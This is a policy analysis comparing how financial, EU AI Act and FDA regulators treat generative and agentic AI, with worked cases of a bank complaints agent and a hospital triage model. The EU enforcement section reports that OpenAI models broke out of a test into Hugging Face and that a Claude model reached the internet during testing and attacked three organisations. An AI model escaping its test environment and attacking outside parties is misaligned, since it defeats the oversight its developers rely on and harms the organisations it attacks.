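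A country can keep generative AI inside its frameworks and still face the complaint that US critics make about excluding it. The FCA, which polices how firms treat customers, has relied on rules that apply to any technology. As in the United States, these general duties give little practical guidance on chatbots.

A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, published in November 2024, found that 75% of responding financial firms were already using AI, and that 46% had only a partial understanding of the AI they used. This suggests that many firms still had work to do to understand their AI. It doesn't show how well SS1/23 was working, because the statement had been in force for about six months and didn't apply to many of those firms.

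### Singapore: a framework for AI itself

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, created a framework for AI instead of extending one designed for models. It proposed guidelines in November 2025 and issued the final version on 7 October 2026. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*), including generative AI and AI agents (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*).

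Under Singapore's guidelines for financial institutions, boards and senior managers should oversee AI risks with clear accountability, and firms should find, assess and manage those risks from design to retirement. Firms should also manage the risks of third parties' AI and apply the guidelines in proportion to risk, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). They have until October 2027 to put oversight and risk management systems in place, and until October 2028 to add controls over each system's life cycle and the skills and capacity to run them.

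Under the 2025 draft, a firm would identify its uses of AI, keep an accurate inventory and assess how material the risks are, according to the MAS statement carried by Mondo Visione. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for Asian financial markets whose members include banks and asset managers, explains in its response to the draft that firms would rate a use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it. Some casual uses, such as summarising research papers, would need little more than a basic policy.

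In March 2026, MAS also published an AI risk management toolkit written with 24 banks, insurers and other firms. It covers traditional, generative and agentic AI, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026). In July, MAS proposed safeguards for AI agents. CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026) reported that agents in wealth management and client engagement could face more safety checks before they carry out a task. In 2027, MAS will ask the industry what further guidance it should give on agents.

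MAS evidently agrees with the US agencies that agents are new and that it has more to learn about them. But it chose to apply its general expectations to agents first and write specific ones later. The US agencies could have followed the same order in their request for information.

### One complaints agent under four regimes

Suppose a large bank wants an AI agent to answer customers' complaints. The agent would read each complaint, look up the account, decide whether the bank was at fault, and write and send a reply without an employee seeing it first. It would run on a language model rented from an outside supplier.

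In the United States, the April guidance excludes both generative AI and agentic AI. The agent is both, so the bank decides for itself how to test it. An OCC examiner may ask about it, and consumer law still applies to every letter.

In Canada, the agent will count as a model from May 2027. The bank would struggle to rate the agent's risk as negligible, because it acts without approval and affects customers directly, and autonomy and customer impact are among the factors OSFI lists for rating risk. The bank would record the agent's purpose, version, data sources, approved uses and limitations, and name the people who reviewed and approved it. Reviewers independent of the builders would check that the agent works and that the bank can explain its replies well enough for this use. The bank would also need a plan for when the agent fails.

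In Britain the same work would mostly fall under SS1/23 already, if the bank is incorporated there and has permission to use its own capital models. It is unclear whether "the model" means a vendor's language model or the whole agent, including its instructions and its access to accounts. A bank that validated only the language model would miss most of what can go wrong.

British complaints rules probably matter more here than the model principles in SS1/23, and they would apply in full without it. A firm must investigate a complaint competently and impartially, normally within eight weeks. After the firm's final response, the customer usually has six months to go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes for free. If the agent wrongly rejects a valid complaint and sends a final response, that six-month period may begin.

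Singapore would phase in its demands. By October 2027, the bank should have the agent in its inventory and have assessed its risk. ASIFMA notes that the draft classed all agents as complex, which would raise the agent's risk rating. The life cycle controls would follow a year later. In the draft, these included human oversight, testing, monitoring and, for some systems, a "kill switch" to disable them.

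| | United States | Canada | Britain | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | April 2026 model guidance | Guideline E-23 | SS1/23 | AI risk guidelines |
| Is the agent covered? | No | Yes | Yes, at banks with approved capital models | Yes |
| Independent testing before launch | The bank decides | Expected, scaled to risk | Expected, scaled to risk | Expected in the draft, scaled to risk |
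| Start | April 2026 | May 2027 | May 2024 | October 2027 and October 2028 |

If a bank launched this agent today, only Britain's model framework would fit it. A Canadian bank could still rely on the narrower 2017 wording, though few would want to, because their supervisor will expect them to have documented the agent by May. Friesen (2026), in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, describes the months until then as the time Canadian banks and insurers have to show how their AI makes decisions.

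None of the three foreign texts specifies the error rate at which the bank should stop the agent or the number of test complaints to use. A Canadian validator has to work those out, as an American one does, but the Canadian supervisor has said the work should be done.

### Burden, vagueness and missing results

Most of the public evidence on how the inclusive approach works comes from consultations, so it consists of firms' predictions and supervisors' replies. Firms have an interest in predicting trouble, but several of their objections are specific enough to judge.

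Suppliers cause the most difficulty. Canadian firms told OSFI that some vendors would not share enough documentation, and asked for time to validate a vendor's update after it had gone live. OSFI granted no grace period and made no allowance for unwilling vendors. It expects each institution to get the documentation it needs. A bank can use a model for limited purposes before validation is complete, under a policy for exceptions, but it would still lack the vendor's documents. OSFI has a more realistic fallback for proprietary techniques. The bank should have controls that assess whether the product gives appropriate answers, and it can check the answers using its own test complaints.

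Singapore's draft went further, because it covered AI that a supplier uses in providing some other service. ASIFMA wanted the scope limited to AI that a firm buys, since nearly every supplier will soon use some AI in the background. MAS seems to have kept the broader scope. Under the final guidelines, institutions are accountable for AI in the services they deliver even when third parties develop or operate it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). This is right for the complaints agent, since the customer dealt with the bank and never chose its supplier, but the case for holding a bank accountable for a courier's route-planning AI is much weaker.

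ASIFMA also feared an "unmanageable inventory" if firms had to list every agent running on the same underlying system. It asked for full records only where AI could materially affect customers or operations. It objected to complexity as a main measure of risk, for much the same reason the OCC gave later in the year. Both arguments are good, and a supervisor can accept them without excluding anything from scope.

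Some of the requests conflict. ASIFMA called the draft too prescriptive on boards and computer hardware and warned that detailed rules would become outdated. In the same response, it asked for templates, sample metrics, a definition of "material AI risk" and more guidance on systems in which several agents work together. Canadian firms also wanted to know how often to review a model, but OSFI declined to specify. Probably no text would satisfy an industry that wants both freedom and certainty. But American banks have freedom without certainty, and the Consumer Bankers Association's letter suggests that some of them would give up a little freedom for more certainty.

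The draft's kill switch provision would benefit from more detail. ASIFMA asked when MAS wants immediate shutdown and when a lesser measure would do, such as slowing a system down or sending its work elsewhere. Switching off the complaints agent would stop the bad letters, but unanswered complaints would pile up, so the bank also needs people who can take over the work. ASIFMA also argued that a firm can't realistically reproduce an AI system's results exactly and should instead be able to audit how the system reached them. If a customer appealed, stored copies of the agent's letter and the records it consulted would be more useful than rerunning the agent.

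Supervisors did adjust their timelines. OSFI had planned to give firms twelve months to prepare, but firms asked for three years and got nearly twenty months. MAS also proposed twelve months, ASIFMA suggested a phased start, and the final guidelines have two start dates. MAS reported "strong support" among respondents for its principles-based approach, and ASIFMA backed the overall direction while disputing many details. Firms that asked for generative AI to be left out altogether are harder to find.

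Nobody knows yet whether customers get fewer wrong letters where supervisors keep generative AI in scope. The Canadian and Singaporean expectations haven't taken effect. The British ones have applied for two and a half years, but banks don't usually publish how many chatbots their validators rejected or how many faults they found. There is also no good evidence on the drawbacks, such as useful tools that banks delayed or dropped. Any results will be hard to interpret, because a few large banks dominate Canadian banking while the United States has thousands of lenders, and the countries also differ in their complaints law and in how closely supervisors watch each firm. The comparison shows that supervisors can write principles covering generative AI and that large industries will prepare to follow them, but it can't show whether the principles work.

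### One bank, several supervisors

The Financial Stability Board consulted in 2026 on sound practices for AI in finance. The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reported in June that the board wanted stronger controls on AI agents because the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed". Financial firms already use agents in customer service, fraud detection and back-office work.

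Generative AI's speed is a better reason than its novelty to give it special attention. A clerk who misreads the refund policy might send forty wrong letters before a colleague notices, while the complaints agent could send thousands overnight, all with the same mistake.

The board's recommendations don't bind its members, which include the Federal Reserve. The Fed had left agents out of its model guidance two months before the board called for tighter controls on them. The two positions don't formally conflict, because the April guidance lets banks control agents as tightly as they like. But if the board settles on a list of sound practices, the US agencies could use it to answer their own question about what should apply to AI, and they will have less reason to keep waiting.

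The differences matter sooner for a bank active in several countries. Suppose an American bank builds the complaints agent in New York and offers it to its operations abroad. Guideline E-23 covers foreign banks' branches in Canada. OSFI also wants a separate rating for any model from a parent company, because the parent's rating may not reflect the risk to the branch. If the parent relied on the American exclusion and never validated the agent, it has no report to send to Toronto. SS1/23 would cover a London subsidiary with its own capital models but not a London branch. In Singapore, any licensed institution is covered.

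ASIFMA's members want to avoid repeating work for Singapore. They asked MAS to accept a parent company's risk framework, a global inventory and a senior risk officer based elsewhere in the region. They also asked which AI counts as Singaporean: a tool that serves clients there, one that staff there use, or any global platform that reaches the country. Finally, they asked MAS to adopt the OECD's definition of an AI system. A shared definition might save them more trouble than shared rules, because a bank can run different tests on one list of systems far more easily than it can keep four lists.

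Such a bank would probably spend the least by validating the agent once, to the strictest standard it faces, and using the results everywhere. Canadian and Singaporean supervisors would then influence how an American bank tests software that its own regulators left out of scope. The bank could also avoid the foreign standards by using the agent only in the United States. Most American banks have no foreign business, so they don't face this choice.

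## General-purpose models in the EU AI Act: proposed exclusion, then separate rules

The EU's AI Act is binding law for almost every industry, unlike the bank supervisors' guidance. Its drafters had to decide how to treat general-purpose AI more than four years before the US bank agencies excluded generative AI. They drafted an exclusion, dropped it, and eventually wrote separate rules for general-purpose models.

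### Sorting AI by what it is for

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021 and based its structure on EU product-safety law, which covers products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Under that law, a manufacturer states what a product is for, works out what could go wrong in that use, and shows that the product meets the requirements before selling it. A company that sells a baby's rattle, for example, has to check whether a baby could choke on it, but doesn't have to test it for unrelated uses.

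The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorted specific uses of AI into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. A system's level depended largely on its "intended purpose", the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. The same text-sorting software could be minimal-risk when a shop uses it on customers' emails and high-risk when an employer uses it on job applications.

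A large language model doesn't fit this scheme, because its developer may state no purpose narrower than answering questions. Without a purpose, nobody can determine how accurate the model needs to be, since a 2% error rate is harmless in film recommendations but alarming in an emergency department. The 2021 proposal could be read narrowly or broadly, and neither result makes much sense. The narrow reading would have imposed no high-risk duties on the developer, because the developer had not named a high-risk use. The broad reading would have required the developer to prepare for every high-risk use that anyone might think of.

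The European Commission proposed rules for AI even though its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) opens by calling AI a "fast evolving family of technologies". The US bank agencies later gave a similar reason for excluding generative AI.

### The exclusion of November 2021

In late 2021, Slovenia held the rotating presidency of the Council, which represents the member states' governments and amends EU laws jointly with the European Parliament. Slovenia drafted a first set of changes to the Act after 18 governments sent written comments. A new Article 52a would have excluded general-purpose AI from the Act unless someone combined it with a high-risk application. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the accompanying explanation that such systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose".

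According to the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2021), the presidency reasoned that a company might build general-purpose AI into its own system while the original developer had little or no influence over whether that system complied with the Act. Any operator that gave the AI a specific purpose and put it on the market or into service for that purpose would therefore count as the provider and take on the provider's duties.

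This exclusion was better argued than the American one of 2026. The presidency identified the part of the framework that did not fit and kept high-risk uses in scope. A hospital that turned a language model into a triage tool would still have been responsible for the tool, whereas the US model guidance does not cover a loan assistant that a bank builds from one.

The same Slovenian text also narrowed the definition of AI to keep traditional software out of the Act, and exempted AI used solely for research and development. The research exemption is now at the centre of the first dispute over enforcement. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*, an academic commentary on the draft, found "lights and shadows, but also some gaps" in it.

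### Who should answer for a model without a purpose

Supporters of the exclusion reasonably argued that developers have limited control over how their models are used. A laboratory that sells access to a language model doesn't know which hospital will use it, on which patients, or whether a nurse will check the answers, so it can't certify a triage system built on the model.

Some of the draft duties were also hard to meet even for ordinary high-risk systems. In the same progress report, the presidency recorded that the requirement for training data to be complete and free of errors looked almost impossible to meet in most cases. A model trained on a large part of the internet could not have met it. Governments also worried about the cost of the paperwork for small companies.

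A steel mill can certify its steel, but someone who builds a triage tool on another company's model needs to know what data the developer used, where the model tends to fail and when it will change, and only the developer can tell them. Several governments had already pointed out in 2021 that the draft Act put most duties on the provider of the finished system, even though many companies might have helped build it. Excluding general-purpose AI would have made this worse by assigning every duty to the company that knew least about the model.

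The proposed exclusion would also have rewarded developers for being vague about what their models were for. A developer that advertised its model for triage would have had all the high-risk duties, while a competitor selling an equally capable model for "answering questions" would have had none. A fault in one popular model would have reached thousands of products whose makers could not fix it.

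On balance, the opponents of a complete exclusion had the better case, but its supporters were right that high-risk requirements do not suit a model with no specific use. The law can address both concerns by giving developers different duties from the people who apply their models, as the EU eventually did.

### Dropping the exclusion

The Council presidency abandoned the exclusion half a year before ChatGPT came out. France took over the presidency in January 2022 and circulated a new text that May. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) reports that France deleted Article 52a and applied some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems". In the text, the Council of the EU (2022) justified this as "a fair sharing of responsibilities along the AI value chain". Developers would have to cooperate with the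 companies that built on their systems, so that those companies could comply.

The Council settled its position in December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release. It kept the French approach but made the duties easy to avoid. A developer only had to rule out all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith. The Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, when ChatGPT was widely known. It wanted duties on the makers of "foundation models" regardless of how the models were used. A note from the Council of the EU late that year, comparing the two versions, described both as attempts to distribute responsibilities more fairly.

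In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued in a joint paper that the Act should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology, and proposed codes of conduct for foundation models instead of binding duties. The French government was resisting a stronger version of the rules its own Council presidency had proposed eighteen months earlier. By then, France had a promising AI developer, Mistral.

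The negotiators also argued about models that developers release for anyone to download. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (December 2023) would have exempted models under a free and open-source licence from most duties if the developer published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and information on the model's design and use. The final law has a smaller exemption, which covers the documentation duties but not those on copyright and training data. The most powerful open models get no exemption.

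### What developers now have to do

The final Act, which became law in 2024, has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. All developers of these models must keep technical documentation and give certain information to the authorities and to companies that build on the models. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

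Extra duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law on developers. The Commission can also designate models below the EU threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model should not be classified as having systemic risk.

Engineers often estimate the number of operations, C, with a simple formula:

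C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), and D is the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, C is about 6.3 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. With 400 billion parameters and the same data, C is 3.6 × 10^25, well above it.

This test avoids the intended-purpose problem because a developer can calculate C without knowing how people will use the model. But C measures training effort and only roughly indicates danger. As training methods improve, newer models below the threshold may be as capable as older ones above it.

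Developers of systemic-risk models must notify the Commission, test their models, protect them against theft, report serious incidents and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The Commission's list of such risks includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights and AI acting outside human control. These duties are not meant to address ordinary errors that affect one person, such as a wrong answer about a patient's chest pain.

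The Act leaves most of the practical detail to a code of practice, published in July 2025. Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote it with comments from more than a thousand companies, researchers and civil-society groups. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty.

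A developer can comply with the Act without signing the code, but then has to show compliance another way. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, notes that such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption that a signatory complies. It also removed the Commission's power to approve the code by a formal legal act.

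Some of the code resembles risk management at a bank. It has developers assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) compares this part of the code with good practice in other safety-critical industries. So the organisational part of older risk frameworks transferred to frontier developers without much trouble, but the tests are newer and less settled.

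### The AI Office starts to enforce

Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from a panel of scientific experts in the meantime. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, also held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers during that period.

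Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information from developers and access to their models, require them to reduce risks, and have models restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, published by the European Commission, still describes dialogue as the "first tool of choice".

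In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face. Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. A trade group for small technology companies, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*, complained that Europe's response to the OpenAI intrusion "has been silence."

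The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of systemic-risk models got additional questions. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

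By mid-October the Office had decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic gave it voluntarily were insufficient and had sent both companies requests about the breaches, according to Euronews, as cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked more questions in November, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

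Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission would confirm only that it was assessing their replies. Four months after gaining its powers, the Office has asked a lot of questions but has not announced a fine or ordered a developer to change anything. That isn't slow for a regulator, but it means nobody knows yet how the powers will work against a company that resists.

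The Act may not apply to these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development of a model before the developer puts it on the market, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers such escapes, and some lawyers told reporters that it does not. However, the Act also requires developers to reduce systemic risks that stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their most powerful models, and a developer can hardly do that for development if it may ignore everything that happens before release. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument is probably stronger for a model already on sale than for one that no customer has used.

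If the lawyers are right, this is the most important exclusion for frontier AI in Europe. The 2021 drafters were presumably thinking of experiments that stay in the laboratory.

The Office may also be understaffed. Forty of its 140 staff worked on AI safety in June, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the nonprofit Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people by 2030 just for supervising general-purpose models. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, Pour Demain and other signatories say that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, so the EU must be able to check claims about training compute and test results.

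### The Omnibus: exclusion by delay

A law called the Digital Omnibus delayed the duties for high-risk uses of AI but not those for general-purpose models, which have come into force. The duties for listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment, now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

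The European Commission had proposed the change in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* on 19 November 2025. Two months earlier, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had said she opposed delaying the Act. She also stressed that standards and national authorities had to be ready (MLex, *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*), but they were not.

Lawmakers justified the delay mostly by pointing out that the technical standards and national bodies needed to apply the Act were not ready. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, for instance, and relies on the standards to define how companies can test for it. Without them, a company that complied on time would have had to guess, and might have had to redo the work when the standards arrived. The national bodies that assess products and enforce the rules were also late. 高 (2026) reported in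 *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission their single contact point for supervision, which was due in August 2025.

This case is strong for AI that needs an outside assessment before sale, because without approved assessors a company cannot get the certificate and the duty becomes a ban. The case is weaker for duties that need no standard. A hospital can log what its AI recommended and put a trained person in charge of it without waiting for a standard. Lawmakers could have started those duties on time. The delay also excuses companies because public bodies missed their own deadlines, and it leaves patients and job applicants without the protection the rules were meant to give them.

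The delay has some advantages over the American exclusion because it has an end date and companies can already read what they will have to do. The Commission had proposed linking the start to the readiness of standards, with December 2027 as the latest date for the listed uses, but lawmakers chose fixed dates. They have already moved a date once and could do so again. The Omnibus also sets out categories for approving outside assessors, with one for generative AI and another that includes agentic AI, so the EU evidently expects somebody to assess these technologies under the ordinary high-risk rules.

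Delaying the high-risk duties gives companies more time to launch systems that may never have to comply. The duties don't apply to a system that was already on the market when they begin, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a product's "safety component", one of the grounds on which AI can be high-risk. AI now counts as a safety component only if its intended purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce danger to people or property. Lawmakers reasonably wanted to spare tools that merely add convenience, but they made the classification depend even more on what a provider says its product is for.

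### A language model in the emergency department

Suppose a public hospital rents access to a large language model and gives it instructions to read the nurse's notes on each new patient and suggest one of five levels of urgency. The law treats this differently depending on when the hospital does it:

| Text | Duties of the model's developer | Duties for the triage system |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Unclear, as the model has no stated purpose | High-risk duties if the system is a medical device needing outside assessment; the list of other high-risk uses includes ambulance dispatch but not hospital triage |
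| Council text, November 2021 | None | As in April; whoever sets the purpose is the provider |
| Council text, May 2022 | Some high-risk duties, and cooperation with those who build on the model | High-risk duties |
| Act as adopted, 2024 | Separate duties, with more above 10^25 operations | High-risk duties; the list now includes emergency triage |
| Position in December 2026 | In force, and the AI Office can enforce them | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |

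The amended Act, set out in full in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the developer to describe the model's capabilities and limits to those who build on it. If the model is above the threshold, the developer also has to test it for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. The developer doesn't have to check whether the model recognises a heart attack from a nurse's abbreviations.

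That will be the hospital's job, because giving a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose makes the hospital the provider of a high-risk system as well as its deployer. The Slovenian proposal of 2021 included this rule, which was kept when the exclusion was dropped. As provider, the hospital will have to assess the risks, test the system's accuracy, document the design, build in logging and make human oversight possible. As deployer, it will have to have trained staff supervise the system, monitor it in use and keep the logs. A public hospital must also assess the effect on patients' fundamental rights before it starts using the system. The Commission is taking comments on a template for that assessment until 15 January 2027.

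If the hospital bought a finished triage product instead, the supplier would take on the provider's duties and the hospital would keep the deployer's. Most hospitals would probably prefer this, since few have anyone who can validate a language model.

Neither set of high-risk duties applies yet. If the hospital switches its system on this month and the system ranks a heart attack below a sprained ankle, the patient can rely on medical, data protection and liability law, but no AI Act duty now in force requires the hospital to have tested the ranking first. The developer may have met all of its own duties, which already apply to the model. The high-risk duties for this use won't apply for at least another year, though some triage software will also have to comply with medical device law.

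The intended-purpose problem also remains in a smaller form. A nurse might paste notes into a general chatbot and ask which patient should go first, even though the hospital has not approved any triage tool. The developer did not intend that use and may forbid it in its terms. It is hard to say who, if anyone, has then become the provider of a triage system.

Which authority enforces the rules will depend on who built the system. The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, with some exceptions, so it might oversee a triage assistant that OpenAI sells and that runs on OpenAI's model. The national authority will supervise a system that the hospital builds on another company's model, as well as hospitals that only use someone else's system.

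A private clinic that launches a triage system in November 2027 may never have to meet the high-risk duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This could be hard to judge with a language model, because the developer may replace the underlying model while the clinic's instructions stay the same. If a new model counts as a significant change, most such systems will lose the exemption within a year or two. If it doesn't, the clinic can keep the exemption indefinitely and will have a reason to avoid redesigning the system, even when a redesign would make it safer.

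## Medical software and aircraft: when exclusion permits use and when it blocks it

In the United States, the supplier of a triage tool for emergency departments would first have to determine whether the tool is a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most new devices that carry real risk before companies may sell them, but software that isn't a device needs no review. Aviation authorities, by contrast, must approve any system that flight safety depends on, so AI that their rules don't yet cover can't be used in those systems.

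### How Congress took some software away from the FDA

Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and software can qualify. In December 2016, Congress narrowed that definition in the 21st Century Cures Act, which excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The act also excluded some "clinical decision support", meaning software that helps health professionals decide what to do for a patient.

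Decision support has to meet four conditions to escape the definition, which the agency explains in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
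4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

Small differences can decide whether software meets the first condition. For example, one blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but a stream of readings from a sensor worn on the arm is a pattern, so software that analyses the stream is a device.

Congress could exclude such software because the fourth condition lets a doctor check the advice and so protect the patient. The FDA doubts that this safeguard works when decisions are urgent, since time pressure worsens automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too much. Software that warns a nurse of sepsis therefore still counts as a device.

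Congress also allowed the health secretary to return excluded software to the FDA's control, after public comment, if the secretary finds it "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences".

### The January 2026 changes

On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on decision support and on wellness products. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the changes as a way to promote innovation in AI. It says that the FDA did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size, and that neither text specifically mentions AI. The decision-support text does list "AI/ML techniques" once, among the methods a developer might describe to doctors. The FDA reissued that guidance on 29 January with a minor correction.

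The biggest change concerns software that gives a doctor a single, specific recommendation. In 2022 the FDA said such software fails the third condition because it directs the doctor instead of offering options. The FDA still holds this view, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA does not define "clinically appropriate," as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes.

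Critics of the 2022 text, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that it added conditions Congress never wrote, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA had rejected a petition against that text only a year earlier, but National Law Review notes that the agency has since loosened some of the positions it defended.

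The old rule was flawed because a developer could satisfy it by padding the one sensible answer with options no doctor would choose. But under the new policy, the developer is the first to judge whether only one option is appropriate. If the software is wrong about that, the doctor sees one wrong answer without the alternatives that might have prompted doubt.

In the FDA's examples, the agency does not oversee software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnosis for the radiologist to revise. If the software also reads the image, the FDA oversees it as a device. Likewise, the FDA does not oversee a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking and blood tests, but it does oversee one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

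These single-answer tools are still legally devices. The FDA has only promised not to enforce the rules against them, and it could withdraw that promise by revising its guidance. Software that meets all four conditions is better protected from a policy change because Congress excluded it.

For wellness products, the FDA looks at what the maker claims and whether the product is low-risk. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), the maker of software that tracks sleep and exercise may claim that healthy habits "may help living well with anxiety", but claiming that the software helps treat an anxiety disorder makes it a medical product. The policy also covers a wristband that estimates blood pressure, provided that the maker has validated the numbers and doesn't suggest a medical use.

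The test for low risk seems to have been written with physical harm in mind. A product fails if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses a technology that is risky without specific controls. The FDA's examples of failures include sunlamps, lasers, implants and needles, but no product that is dangerous because of what it tells people. A chatbot could do serious damage to a lonely teenager through conversation alone. The FDA warns that a product's inclusion under the wellness policy doesn't establish that it is safe or effective.

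Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software the day after these revisions. Developers whose software still counts as a medical device lost one source of advice on what evidence to collect.

### A chatbot for patients and a tool for doctors

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that interprets symptoms. A man tells it that his chest feels tight when he climbs stairs, and it replies that he may have angina and should see a doctor this week. The chatbot fails the third condition because it advises a patient. The FDA states that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, though the agency may choose not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products.

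Suppose the man types the same words into a general-purpose chatbot and gets the same reply. Its maker offers it as an assistant for almost anything and doesn't claim that it diagnoses disease. According to MedTech Dive, commercial chatbots of this kind don't currently fall under the FDA's purview. The man runs the same risk either way, but the law treats the two products differently because of what their makers say they are for. Europe's rules on intended purpose have the same weakness.

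A general chatbot stays outside medical device regulation because its maker hasn't given it a medical purpose. The wellness policy isn't the reason, since a product loses its wellness status if its interface refers to specific diseases or guides treatment, and a general chatbot routinely does both.

A tool for doctors has an easier route. Suppose a language model reads a patient's record, suggests three possible diagnoses, and shows the clinical guideline passage that supports each one. The model analyses text rather than images and gives a professional a list of options, so it meets the first three conditions.

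The fourth criterion is harder to meet. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm and what data they used, so that a doctor can judge whether it suits the patient. One of its examples is software trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites to recommend follow-up after a mammogram. The software remains a device because the doctor can't tell which information it used or which variables influenced the result.

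A language model has no such list of variables, so under a strict interpretation hardly any tool built on one would fall outside the definition. But the FDA accepts other approaches as long as the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice. A doctor who reads the guideline passage can check the recommendation without understanding the model, much as she could check a colleague's suggestion. This interpretation seems more sensible, though it only works if the passage is real and the doctor reads it.

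| Tool | Device? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot that a user asks about symptoms | Outside the FDA's purview at present | No medical claim |
| Chatbot sold to interpret symptoms | Yes | It advises patients |
| Suggested diagnoses for a doctor, with checkable sources | Probably not | The doctor can review the basis |
| The same suggestions without sources | Yes | The doctor can't review the basis |
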